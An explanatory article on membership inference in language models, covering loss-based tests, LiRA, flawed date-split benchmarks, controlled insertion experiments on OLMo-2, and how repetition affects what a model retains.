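# Can language models tell what was and was not in their training data?

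## What does it mean for something to have been in a model's training data?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. To build one, developers gather a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, as training data. They then adjust the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts those documents well. The finished model consists of these weights and contains no list of the documents, though people often want one. A novelist may suspect that a developer used her book, and a researcher may need to know whether a model did well on an exam because of its ability or because the answers were in its training data. Users would benefit too, because a model that could tell what its training data lacked would be better able to answer "I don't know".

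Researchers call a text a member if it was in a model's training data and a non-member if it was not. Membership inference means using the model's behaviour to decide which a text is. How well anyone can do this depends on what "in the training data" means, and the phrase has at least four readings that can give different answers for the same text.

### Prediction and loss

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how badly it did. For a text of T tokens,

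loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all earlier tokens)].

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of the text "She sold the boat" the probabilities 0.05, 0.01, 0.4 and 0.005, in order. The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 4.61, 0.92 and 5.30. They add up to 13.8, so the loss is about 3.45 nats per token. Equivalently, multiplying the four probabilities shows that the model gives the whole text a probability of one in a million.

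Real values fall in this range. Using OLMo-2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, Nik Khah (2026) measured a median loss of 1.90 nats per token on famous literary lines and 3.57 on plain modern sentences written for the study (*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*). These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 15% and 3%.

Training lowers the loss by small steps. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write the step as

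new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on a batch of examples),

where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small constant. If "She sold the boat" is in the batch, the step moves the weights so that this sentence becomes more probable. Should "sold" go from 0.01 to 0.02 and "boat" from 0.005 to 0.025, the loss falls to 2.88 and the sentence is ten times as likely as before. Members should therefore have somewhat lower loss than they would have had as non-members, and most of membership inference starts from there.

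Training on a document should lower the model's loss on it, but the effect may be tiny. Developers usually train on the whole collection only about once, as Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, so a document that occurs once contributes to one update of the weights, and every later batch changes them again. A low loss also has other causes. A stock phrase or a counting sequence is easy to predict whether or not that instance was in the training data, which is why some tests compare the loss with that of a reference model, a second model whose training data did not include the text.

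### Four readings of "in the training data"

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text into which they had inserted passages, including biographies of invented people. The biography of one of them, Dora Sloan, includes the sentence "Dora was born in Phoenix, Arizona". If this biography is the only text about her, was the sentence "Dora Sloan was born in Phoenix, Arizona" in the training data?

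The exact string was not in the training data, because the surname prevents an exact match, but a near-copy or paraphrase was. The fact was there too, and would have been even if the biography had called her a native of Phoenix and shared hardly a word with the sentence in question. On the loosest reading, any mention of the entity counts, so the biography could have given her e-mail address and said nothing about her birth.

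Which reading matters depends on who is asking. Copyright protects expression, so a publisher cares mostly about strings and close copies. A company guarding a secret cares whether the information gets out, however it is worded. In an example from Duan and colleagues, "Product launch in Q2, 2025" is as damaging a leak as "Q2 2025 release".

In practice, most researchers define membership by matching strings, but don't require the whole text to match exactly. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a common rule counts a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with some training document. If n is small, nearly every text counts as a member. Duan and colleagues found that in held-out documents from the Pile, a public training collection, on average 41% of the 7-grams in biomedical papers and 77% of those in GitHub code also occurred in the training part. A large n misses copies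 in which one word has been changed every few lines. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) instead counts a sequence as a member if it lies within a distance ε of some training sequence, which requires an exact match when ε is zero.

Near-copies matter because they can have much of the effect of exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted artificial 100-token sequences in training data together with altered versions, and measured how many exact copies would have had the same effect on a membership test as the altered ones. A version with 10 tokens replaced at random was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy in the two models for which they give figures. With half the tokens replaced, it was still equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19. Preserving the meaning of the replaced words made little difference, and paraphrases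 had an effect mainly when they reused the same tokens.

That last result concerns memory of a particular string, but models can still learn facts from paraphrases. When Wei and colleagues trained models on varied paraphrases of the biographies instead of repeated copies, the models could still supply the personal details. At high repetition, the larger model did so more accurately from the name alone than its counterpart trained on verbatim copies. However, training on paraphrased exam questions did not enable the model to answer the originals. A paraphrase can thus teach a fact without making the original sentence look familiar, though in some cases it seems to do neither.

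### Completing a text that was removed

A model can complete a passage word for word even when that exact passage was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining models in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded where it produced the next 25 exactly. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, this yielded about 152,000 sequences of 50 tokens. They deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

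The researchers found near-duplicates in the data for every surviving sequence they looked up. For example, one sequence came from a genealogy site's page on the Irish McSweeney family and another from the same site's page on the English Ragsdale family, and the wording is identical apart from the names and a date. If one such page is deleted, a model can still learn the template from the others. A much harsher filter, which removed any passage sharing even five consecutive tokens with the listed sequences, discarded almost a third of the data and brought the share that survived down to about 1%. Predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, made up a larger share of the remaining sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design on a different model, OLMo-2-1B, and boilerplate, especially software licences, was again prominent among the texts that the model could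 complete.

Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent to be in the models' training data, and trained existing models further on up to 2,000 corrupted copies. In one variant, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones, so long runs of the original almost never survived. Even a model with half a billion parameters then completed one of the texts, a social-media post, word for word. A developer could use this method to train a model on test answers without an n-gram check detecting them.

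So recitation is good evidence that something very close to the text was in the data, and weaker evidence that the exact string was. But *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* stresses that failing to extract a text from a model is no evidence that the text was absent from the data, because models do not memorize all their training data and a given procedure does not extract everything they do memorize.

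### Counting copies

Membership is also a matter of degree. The web holds many copies of some sentences and one copy of others, and training on each copy changes the weights further. The copy count is the number of times a text or fact occurs in the training data. According to Nik Khah, one sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* occurs about a hundred times in the main training collection of the OLMo-2 models and about ten times in the Pile. Calling it a member of both is true but leaves out this roughly tenfold difference.

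For most leading models, nobody outside the company can check such numbers. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) ran its experiments on older models because developers do not fully disclose the training data of recent ones, and that data may already include widely circulated tests. The developers of OLMo-2 and of Pythia, another family of open models, did publish their training data, which outsiders can search with an index.

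*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built such an index from a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The endings that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so a program can count its two occurrences by finding only the first and last of them. The same procedure works on a trillion tokens and takes less than 20 milliseconds on average for a string of any length. The original indexes covered four public collections totaling 5 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace, a tool for linking a model's answers to matching training text, uses the same technique.

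Infini-gram counts exact matches of a token sequence, so its count is a lower bound on how often a passage appears in the indexed text. A curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, or a line break in a different place, makes a different token sequence. Nik Khah found that a 140-word paragraph typically returns zero even when the collection holds many copies of the book. A zero therefore means only that this token sequence is absent from the indexed text, which may still contain paraphrases, translations or the same fact in other words. The index may also leave out some of the training data, as the one for OLMo-2 omits a short final stage of training. A plausible alteration of a known text may not be new either. When Nik Khah changed words in twelve famous lines to make non-members, two of the results turned out to be variants that people had actually written.

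Developers face the same limit when they try to keep test questions out of their data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scan for shared 8-grams and notes that the scan will miss paraphrased or translated items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of the Olmo models by meaning rather than wording. It found differently worded equivalents of problems from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, in every training dataset it examined.

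Researchers can also know what was in the training data by controlling what goes into it. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing matching documents from the rest of the data. Because the assignment was random, members and non-members differ in age, style or difficulty only by chance.

### Trace, readout and report

Asking whether a language model can "tell" that a text was in its training data raises three separate questions: whether the text left a trace in the model, whether an outsider can detect that trace, and whether the model itself can report it.

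A trace is a difference that the text made. The survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, describes a measure of this, counterfactual memorization, which in terms of loss comes to

trace(x) = average loss on x of models trained without x − average loss on x of models trained with x.

Retraining a model for every document would cost far too much, so researchers leave out many documents at once. Hubble provides matched pairs of models whose training data are essentially the same except for texts inserted into one model's data.

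An outsider normally has only one model of such a pair and has to guess what the other would have done. The result then depends heavily on the method. In one Hubble model, Wikipedia passages inserted four times already had measurably lower loss, but a test of whether the model could reproduce them first showed an effect at sixteen copies. The direction of the question can matter too. The inserted data also included chat logs that indirectly revealed users' personalities. The models chose at close to chance when given a username and ten candidate personalities, but when given the personality and ten usernames, the best model was right 34% of the time on chats inserted 64 times.

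A model can also be asked about its training data, and what it says in reply is called self-report. Its answer to "Were you trained on this book?" is a string of predicted tokens, which does not have to draw on whatever trace the book left. The answer can be right for unrelated reasons, for instance because the training data included news articles about which books the developer used. A correct answer is therefore not enough to show that the model has access to the trace.

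### Scoring a test

Most outside tests give each text a score, and the simplest treats a lower loss as a sign of membership. Researchers usually summarize the results with the AUC, the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. Suppose three members have losses of 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1, and three non-members have losses of 2.2, 3.0 and 3.6. The member has the lower loss in six of the nine member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. On passages from little-read books, the loss test on Hubble's largest model had an AUC of 0.54 for texts inserted once, 0.73 for those inserted 16 times and 1.0 for those inserted 256 times.

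Average accuracy can mislead anyone who needs to make an accusation. Carlini and colleagues imagine one test that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and is right half the time about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. The two tests have the same accuracy, but only the first ever gives an answer reliable enough to act on. The researchers therefore recommend fixing a low false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members the test wrongly calls members, and reporting the true-positive rate, which is the share of members it correctly identifies at that setting.

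Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high when members are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are members, and a test detects 5% of members at that rate. It would flag 5 members and 99 non-members.

In the same paper, a very high loss was better evidence that an image was absent from the training data than a very low loss was that it was present. The loss test was right 60% of the time overall on an image classifier. Only 48% of the images with the lowest 1% of losses were members, although the test rated these as the most likely members. All of the images with the highest 1% of losses were non-members. That classifier had fitted its training images closely. Language models trained on each document about once do not show the same contrast between members and non-members, and the tests that Duan and colleagues tried on them barely beat guessing in most settings.

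Error rates also depend on how the evaluator defines membership. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each member text with a random one. At a threshold where the loss test wrongly flagged 10% of true non-members, it flagged none of the altered texts. That is a perfect score if membership requires an exact match, but an auditor looking for near-copies would count every altered text as a miss.

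## Can an outside test tell whether one document was used in training?

To check a single document, an auditor usually starts with the probability the model gives each token in it. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with public weights, and some companies' interfaces return them. Most tests combine the probabilities into one score and classify the document as training data if the score passes a threshold. The probabilities also depend on how predictable the text would be to a model that hadn't trained on it, and the tests differ mainly in how they correct for this.

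### Tests that need only one model

Write ℓ(t) for log p(token t | all earlier tokens), the log-probability of token t in a text of T tokens. The plain loss test reverses the sign of the loss, so that a higher score points towards membership:

loss score = −loss = average of the ℓ(t).

"She sold the boat", with its loss of 3.45, scores −3.45.

One correction for predictability uses zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so the compressed size is a rough measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model:

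zlib score = [ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(T)] / (compressed size in bytes).

Some versions put the average log-probability on top instead of the sum.

Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, ignores most of the text and uses only the tokens with the lowest probabilities. The thought behind it is that an unfamiliar text will probably contain a few very improbable words, whereas training should have made even the odd words in a member somewhat less improbable:

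Min-K% score = average of the lowest K% of the ℓ(t).

With K set to 50, the score of "She sold the boat" is −4.95, the average of −4.61 for "sold" and −5.30 for "boat". Researchers use smaller values of K, such as 20, on longer texts.

A low probability is not always a surprise, though. If the model gives a hundred words a probability of 0.01 each, any of them is as likely as the rest. If it gives one word 0.99 and another 0.01, the second word is a real surprise. Min-K%++ therefore compares each log-probability with what the model's own prediction would lead one to expect at that position:

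z(t) = (ℓ(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t),

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the next token comes from the model's own distribution. In the first case μ is −4.61, the same as the log-probability of the word that occurred. In the second it is −0.06, so the word with probability 0.01 falls far below expectation. The score is the average of the lowest K% of the z(t).

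### Tests that compare models

A more direct way to judge how hard a text is to predict is to ask how well another model predicts it. The reference test subtracts one loss from the other:

ratio score = (loss under the reference model) − (loss under the model being tested).

If a reference model has a loss of 3.60 on "She sold the boat", the score is 0.15 nats per token. The score gets its name because a difference of log-probabilities is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

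The ideal reference would be the same model trained without the document, but outsiders almost never have that model. Duan and colleagues tried several public models as references and found that most performed poorly. One problem is that developers all collect text from the same web, so a reference model may well have been trained on the document too.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, uses many reference models. The auditor trains a number of models on random subsets of the data, so that some had the text x and some did not, and records the loss on x under each. This gives two distributions of losses, which the auditor approximates with bell curves. The score compares how well each curve fits the loss under the model being tested:

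LiRA score = p_in(loss on x) / p_out(loss on x).

Suppose that models trained with x have losses around 3.40, that models trained without it have losses around 3.50, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. A loss of 3.42 is then 3.3 times as probable under the first group's curve as under the second's. Because the auditor fits the curves separately for every text, a text that is easy for all models is not flagged for that reason alone. The method requires training all those models. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without x and measures how unusual the observed loss would be among them.

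### Why early successes did not hold up

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a dataset whose members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members were articles from 2023 or later. The AUC was 0.74 on one of Meta's LLaMA models. On a similar dataset of books, BookMIA, it was 0.88 for OpenAI's GPT-3. At least ten new methods followed, and their developers evaluated them on these datasets or on others built the same way, with old documents as members and documents from after the model's release as non-members.

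This recipe is flawed because a text's words reveal its age. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a simple classifier on word counts, with no access to any language model. It separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA, higher than the membership tests had reached. The most predictive words on WikiMIA included "2014", "2022" and "2023". On BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", fragments of contractions, because formatting differed between the two groups.

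Matching publication dates did not solve the problem. For an earlier study of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, Meeus and others had chosen members and non-members with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. They reported an AUC of 0.86 for their membership test. The word-count classifier scored above 0.99 on the same books, mostly because the library's template text had changed over the years. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier still scored 0.89. The books the library put online later contained fewer old spellings such as "mediæval" and fewer racial slurs.

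Das and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They called their classifiers "blind" because they used only the text, not the model. A high AUC on such data can't show whether a membership test is detecting members or only telling old texts from new ones.

Duan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the Pile, whose creators had set aside a random part as test data. On the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUC over the whole collection was 0.513 for the loss test, 0.515 for zlib, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference test. The main exception was code from GitHub, where zlib reached 0.69.

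That exception may be another artefact. Much of the held-out code overlaps heavily with the training data, and Duan and colleagues had removed the non-members that overlapped most. The remaining non-members were an unusual selection of code, which the word-count classifier separated from the members with an AUC of 0.68. When they applied a stricter filter, which removed non-members sharing more than 20% of their 7-grams with the training data, the classifier's AUC rose to 0.86 on code and from about 0.5 to 0.78 on biomedical papers. Filtering a random split can therefore reintroduce the difference between members and non-members that randomization removed.

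### Sampled continuations and active reconstruction

Two newer approaches look for evidence beyond the probabilities of the original text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only text that the model writes, so the test also works on commercial models that do not reveal probabilities. They give the model the first half of a document, sample 50 or 100 continuations, and compare each with the true second half. One of their measures is

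coverage = (tokens of the true ending that lie in a matching run of at least L tokens) / (all tokens of the true ending).

If the ending has 100 tokens and a continuation reproduces one run of 8 and another of 12, the coverage is 0.20 for any L up to 8. The document's score is the highest coverage among the continuations.

This test had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 on Wikipedia articles split by date. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder dataset from old and new versions of the same articles, on which the AUC fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.64 across the models they tested. The AUC was 0.53 or 0.54 on the random split of the Pile. The method can run where the older tests could not, but like them, it does much worse when the training and non-training texts are similar.

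Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, train the model further before testing it. They take a copy of the model, give it the opening of each candidate document, and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the true ending. Rewarding only the true ending could teach the model the text, so they add endings from other documents and reward the best match to any of the endings. They then sample new continuations and score their similarity to the true ending. They hypothesize that the model will recover documents from its original training data more easily, because their text is already latent in the weights.

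Active reconstruction reached an AUC of 0.92 on arXiv papers and the open model Olmo 3. But the non-members were later papers than the members, and the baseline results were odd. The plain loss test scored 0.71, far above its usual result on a random split, and Min-K%++ scored 0.37, well below guessing. Both scores would make sense if the two groups of papers differed in ways other than membership. The best check is a set of olympiad mathematics problems that Yin and colleagues divided at random before fine-tuning a model on one part. On these problems, active reconstruction had an AUC of 0.705, against 0.703 for the reference test. It did better on paraphrased problems, with 0.69 against 0.60, and it needs no reference model, although it does need the weights. Because the model was fine-tuned on the members, these figures may not carry over to a document that appeared once among trillions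 of training tokens.

### LiRA with thousands of trained models

The poor results on random splits could mean that the practical tests are too weak, or that a single document affects a model too little for any test to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these explanations by running LiRA at a scale no real auditor could match. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. Each model's training data was a random half of a fixed pool, so membership did not depend on a document's age or style. They used 128 reference models for each attack, since doubling that to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

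LiRA beat guessing, but not by much. When the researchers trained each model once on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recipe, the AUC was below 0.70 at every size. It was 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the one with about a billion. The AUC varied irregularly with model size, and the researchers could not fully explain why. When they held the amount of training data fixed, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

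Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues instead trained it for two passes over half as much data. For a larger model trained for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

LiRA was often wrong even about the texts it scored highest. Of the top 1,000 texts for one model, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from a random choice from the pool. The classification of a given text also changed with the order of the training batches, and many training texts had about an even chance of being classified correctly.

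The model also could not readily recite the members that were correctly identified. Hayes and colleagues estimated that extracting even the easiest of them with 90% confidence would take about 230,000 attempts. A membership test can therefore detect that a text was used in training even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

These experiments are close to a best case for an auditor, who would not have 128 models trained with the developer's own recipe. But the models were small and were trained on little data by current standards. By comparison, OLMo-2 1B was trained on roughly 4,000 tokens per parameter before its final stage.

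### A coin flip for every document

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured what one document does to a model of that kind, OLMo-2 1B. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained this model on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training, during which the step size η shrinks steadily to zero. The institute published the weights from before and after this stage, along with the data and the random seed that fixes the data's order. The researchers could therefore repeat the stage with the same batches in the same order and change only the documents they wanted to study.

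They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training began. A coin flip decided which of the two went into the training data. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens. The institute's released model served as a comparison, since its mid-training data were otherwise the same.

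The main results concern 4,832 of the pairs, in which the inserted document appeared once and was new to the model. To check that it was new, the researchers searched the earlier training data for shared runs of at least 40 words. For each document they computed

gain = (average log-probability per token in their model) − (the same in the twin),

and for each pair they subtracted the gain of the document left out from the gain of the document put in. The average difference was 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, and chance could not plausibly produce an average this large over so many pairs. One exposure to a document does leave a trace, then, at least on average.

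Detecting that trace in a single document is much harder. The table gives results for the main tests, with one threshold for all kinds of documents.

| What the auditor has | Test | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| The model alone | zlib | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| The model alone | Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| The model alone | Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.5% |
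| The published model from before mid-training | Ratio | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| A model trained on the twin's data in another order | Ratio | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The twin | Ratio | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| The twin | Standardized ratio | 0.778 | 8.8% |

Without a reference model, every test had an AUC within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best, at 0.566, was a simplified variant of Min-K%++ that averages ℓ(t) − μ(t) over all tokens. These tests mostly rank texts by how predictable they are, and the researchers had matched the pairs on predictability, so the tests had little basis for telling the two texts in a pair apart.

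With the twin as a reference, the test reached a respectable AUC of 0.767, but it caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate. The gains of members and non-members overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

The standardized ratio addresses part of this. It takes d(t), the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token, and divides the average by its estimated uncertainty:

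standardized ratio = (mean of d) / (standard deviation of d / √T_eff),

where T_eff is the number of tokens after an allowance for the fact that neighbouring tokens tend to move together. A small average difference then counts for more if it is consistent across a long text. This raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 8.8%.

Detection also depended on the kind of document. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the ratio detected 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers, although the average effect per token was similar. The posts are short and often formulaic, and their scores vary less. Across all sources, the separate thresholds detected 16.5% of members with the ratio and 31.4% with the standardized ratio. Setting these thresholds requires known non-members from each source.

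More text improved the test only up to a point. For long arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but using the rest of the paper barely raised it further. At that length, the main uncertainty came from differences between whole documents.

### Documents that neither model had seen

The largest source of error was training on similar text. The arXiv papers that the researchers left out also became more probable, by 0.0421 nats per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. The effect of inserting a paper was only 0.0232 nats per token. An auditor who took any gain over the reference model as a sign that a document was in the training data would mostly be measuring the effect of related documents.

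This also means that the experiment does not isolate the effect of one document on an otherwise identical model. The researchers inserted thousands of documents together, and the uneven spillover accounts for much of the overlap between members and non-members. Two official runs that used the same data in different orders gave almost the same probabilities, so one document might be easier to detect if everything else were held fixed. But real auditors have less control than the researchers did, because their reference model's training data will usually differ from the target's by far more than 0.135%.

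Groups of documents are much easier to test than single documents, because random variation between documents averages out. With the twin as a reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for a test that detects training in 80% of the cases where it took place and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where it did not (80% power at the 5% level). The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published model from before mid-training.

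Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found a similar pattern on Pythia without a reference model. The AUC on arXiv text was 0.50 for a sentence, 0.70 for a document and 0.94 for a collection of 500 documents.

However, spillover does not average out if the comparison documents come from a different source. Banaei and colleagues tested 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on, using StackExchange posts as the non-members, and the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Thirteen documents are enough only if the auditor also has comparable documents that were certainly not in the training data.

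### Repetition, fading and later training

The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of times a paper was inserted, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. At a 1% false-positive rate, the ratio caught 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher counts, so one or two non-members determined each threshold.

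At the end of mid-training, documents from early in the stage were about as easy to detect as documents from late in it. Copies of the model saved every 1,000 updates show that the early documents had a larger effect at first but lost most of it. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token soon after insertion, and at most 21% of it survived to the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, the peak was only 0.0217, because η had become small, but 82% survived. The final effect was about 0.018 in both cases. The larger peak and the greater loss happened to cancel with this schedule, and a developer who reduced η differently could get a different result.

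Before releasing a model as an assistant, developers train it further on example conversations, people's preferences between answers and tasks with checkable solutions. Banaei and colleagues put both their model and the twin through the institute's full post-training recipe. At the checkpoint corresponding to the released assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC of the ratio fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the share of members caught was 4.7%, slightly higher than before. But the documents with the strongest effects were often different after post-training, and the correlation across pairs between the effects before and after was only 0.32. Post-training therefore preserved the evidence that the documents as a group were in the data much better than the evidence about any particular document.

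The study covers one model with a billion parameters and one stage of its training. Larger models might retain more, and the effect of a document from the 4 trillion tokens before mid-training would have had longer to fade. The conditions favoured the auditor in one respect, because every inserted document began at the start of a training window, as it did when the researchers scored it. They chose the plain ratio as their test in advance but added the standardized ratio, the separate thresholds and the tests on collections later, so those results are more exploratory. They did not include tests that use the model's gradients or internal activity.

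### What a positive or a negative result is worth

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 documents, half of them members, and uses the ratio to the twin at the setting that flags 3.8% of members and 1% of non-members. The test flags 190 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, so a flagged document has about a 79% chance (190/240) of being a member.

If only one document in a hundred is a member, false alarms again swamp the correct ones, and a flagged document is a member only about 4% of the time. Bayes' rule gives both answers:

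odds of membership after a positive = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate) = odds before × 3.8.

A factor of 3.8 is useful if the auditor already has good reason to suspect that the document was in the training data, but it is far too small to pick out training documents from a large collection in which most documents weren't used.

Banaei and colleagues also asked how many members an auditor could flag while aiming to keep non-members to 5% of all those flagged. Using the plain ratio, the auditor flagged no one, even when half the candidates were members. Using the standardized ratio, the auditor flagged about 54 of the 4,832 members, along with 3 non-members. When members made up 5% of the candidates or fewer, the standardized ratio also led to essentially no members being flagged.

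A negative result is even less informative. In the example with equal numbers, the test leaves 4,810 members and 4,950 non-members unflagged, so an unflagged document still has a 49% chance of being a member, down from 50% before the test. The standardized ratio lowers the chance only to 48%.

A negative result is more informative when documents are repeated in training. If every member had appeared eight times, and the rough figure of 79% is right, a negative would lower the chance of membership from 50% to about 18%. That would be real evidence against eight copies, but the test would still miss nearly every document that appeared only once.

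## How does repetition in the training data change what a model retains?

When researchers insert extra copies of a text into the training data, as Banaei and colleagues did, the text becomes easier to detect. On the web, however, people copy some texts more than others because they like them, quote them or teach them. A model may then predict a much-copied sentence well because of the copies, or because of whatever made people copy it.

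### The same sentence in two collections

Nik Khah tried to separate these causes using two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose developers assembled their training data independently. Nik Khah counted exact copies, in both collections, of sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Many sentences were therefore common in one collection and rare in the other.

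The plain loss test did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on sentences with a few. On OLMo-2 1B, its AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. These differences are within the margin of error. The AUC was 0.83 on twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, taken from sources such as *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address.

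These groups contain different sentences, though, and some sentences are simply harder to predict. Nik Khah therefore also compared each sentence with itself, using one model from each family:

loss difference = (loss under OLMo-2) − (loss under Pythia)

count difference = log(copies in OLMo-2's data + 1) − log(copies in Pythia's data + 1).

If extra copies help a model retain a sentence, the loss difference should fall as the count difference rises. The difficulty of the sentence largely cancels out because both models are tested on the same words. One family might still be better at predicting Melville's prose for reasons unrelated to the number of copies, so Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same novel.

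The correlation had the expected sign but was very weak, at −0.084 for the pair of models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for the pair with about 13 billion. The number of copies therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. When Nik Khah randomly shuffled the losses within each book, a correlation at least this strong occurred 1.6% of the time for the smaller pair and 6.7% of the time for the larger. Comparing whole novels instead gave a correlation of −0.94 for the smaller pair. This is not strong evidence of memory, because it rests on six points and the correlation was weaker (−0.49) for the larger models, which should memorize more.

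### Fame and one-word edits

The loss test works above roughly a thousand copies, but for text that common, the counts in the two collections follow a similar pattern. All twelve famous lines were more common in OLMo-2's data, and the ratio between the two counts varied only about sixfold across them, compared with 27-fold for ordinary sentences. Comparing the model families therefore can't separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. A famous line might be easy to predict because of its exact copies, because of misquotations, imitations and discussions of it, or because its wording is memorable.

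The choice of non-members can also create an apparent effect of memory. For 92 of the ordinary sentences, Nik Khah made a non-member by replacing one word with a near-synonym and checking that the new sentence had no exact match in OLMo-2's data. The original had the lower loss in at least 92% of pairs at every model size, typically by about 0.4 nats per token. In the two smaller models, this gap was about the same whether the original had a few copies or a few hundred, so it can't be due mainly to memory. Jane Austen's "quite a week" is better English than the edited "rather a week", and a model can predict it more easily without having trained on that sentence. A test that picked the original from each pair would therefore look like an excellent membership test even if it mainly detected more natural wording. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with plain modern sentences instead of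 edited versions, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, although the members were the same.

One result for the famous lines hints at real memory. The gap between them and their edited versions grew from 0.55 nats per token in the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. The lines were equally famous for every model, and the gap did not grow as much for any group of ordinary sentences. But there were only twelve famous lines, and Nik Khah ran the largest models at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise.

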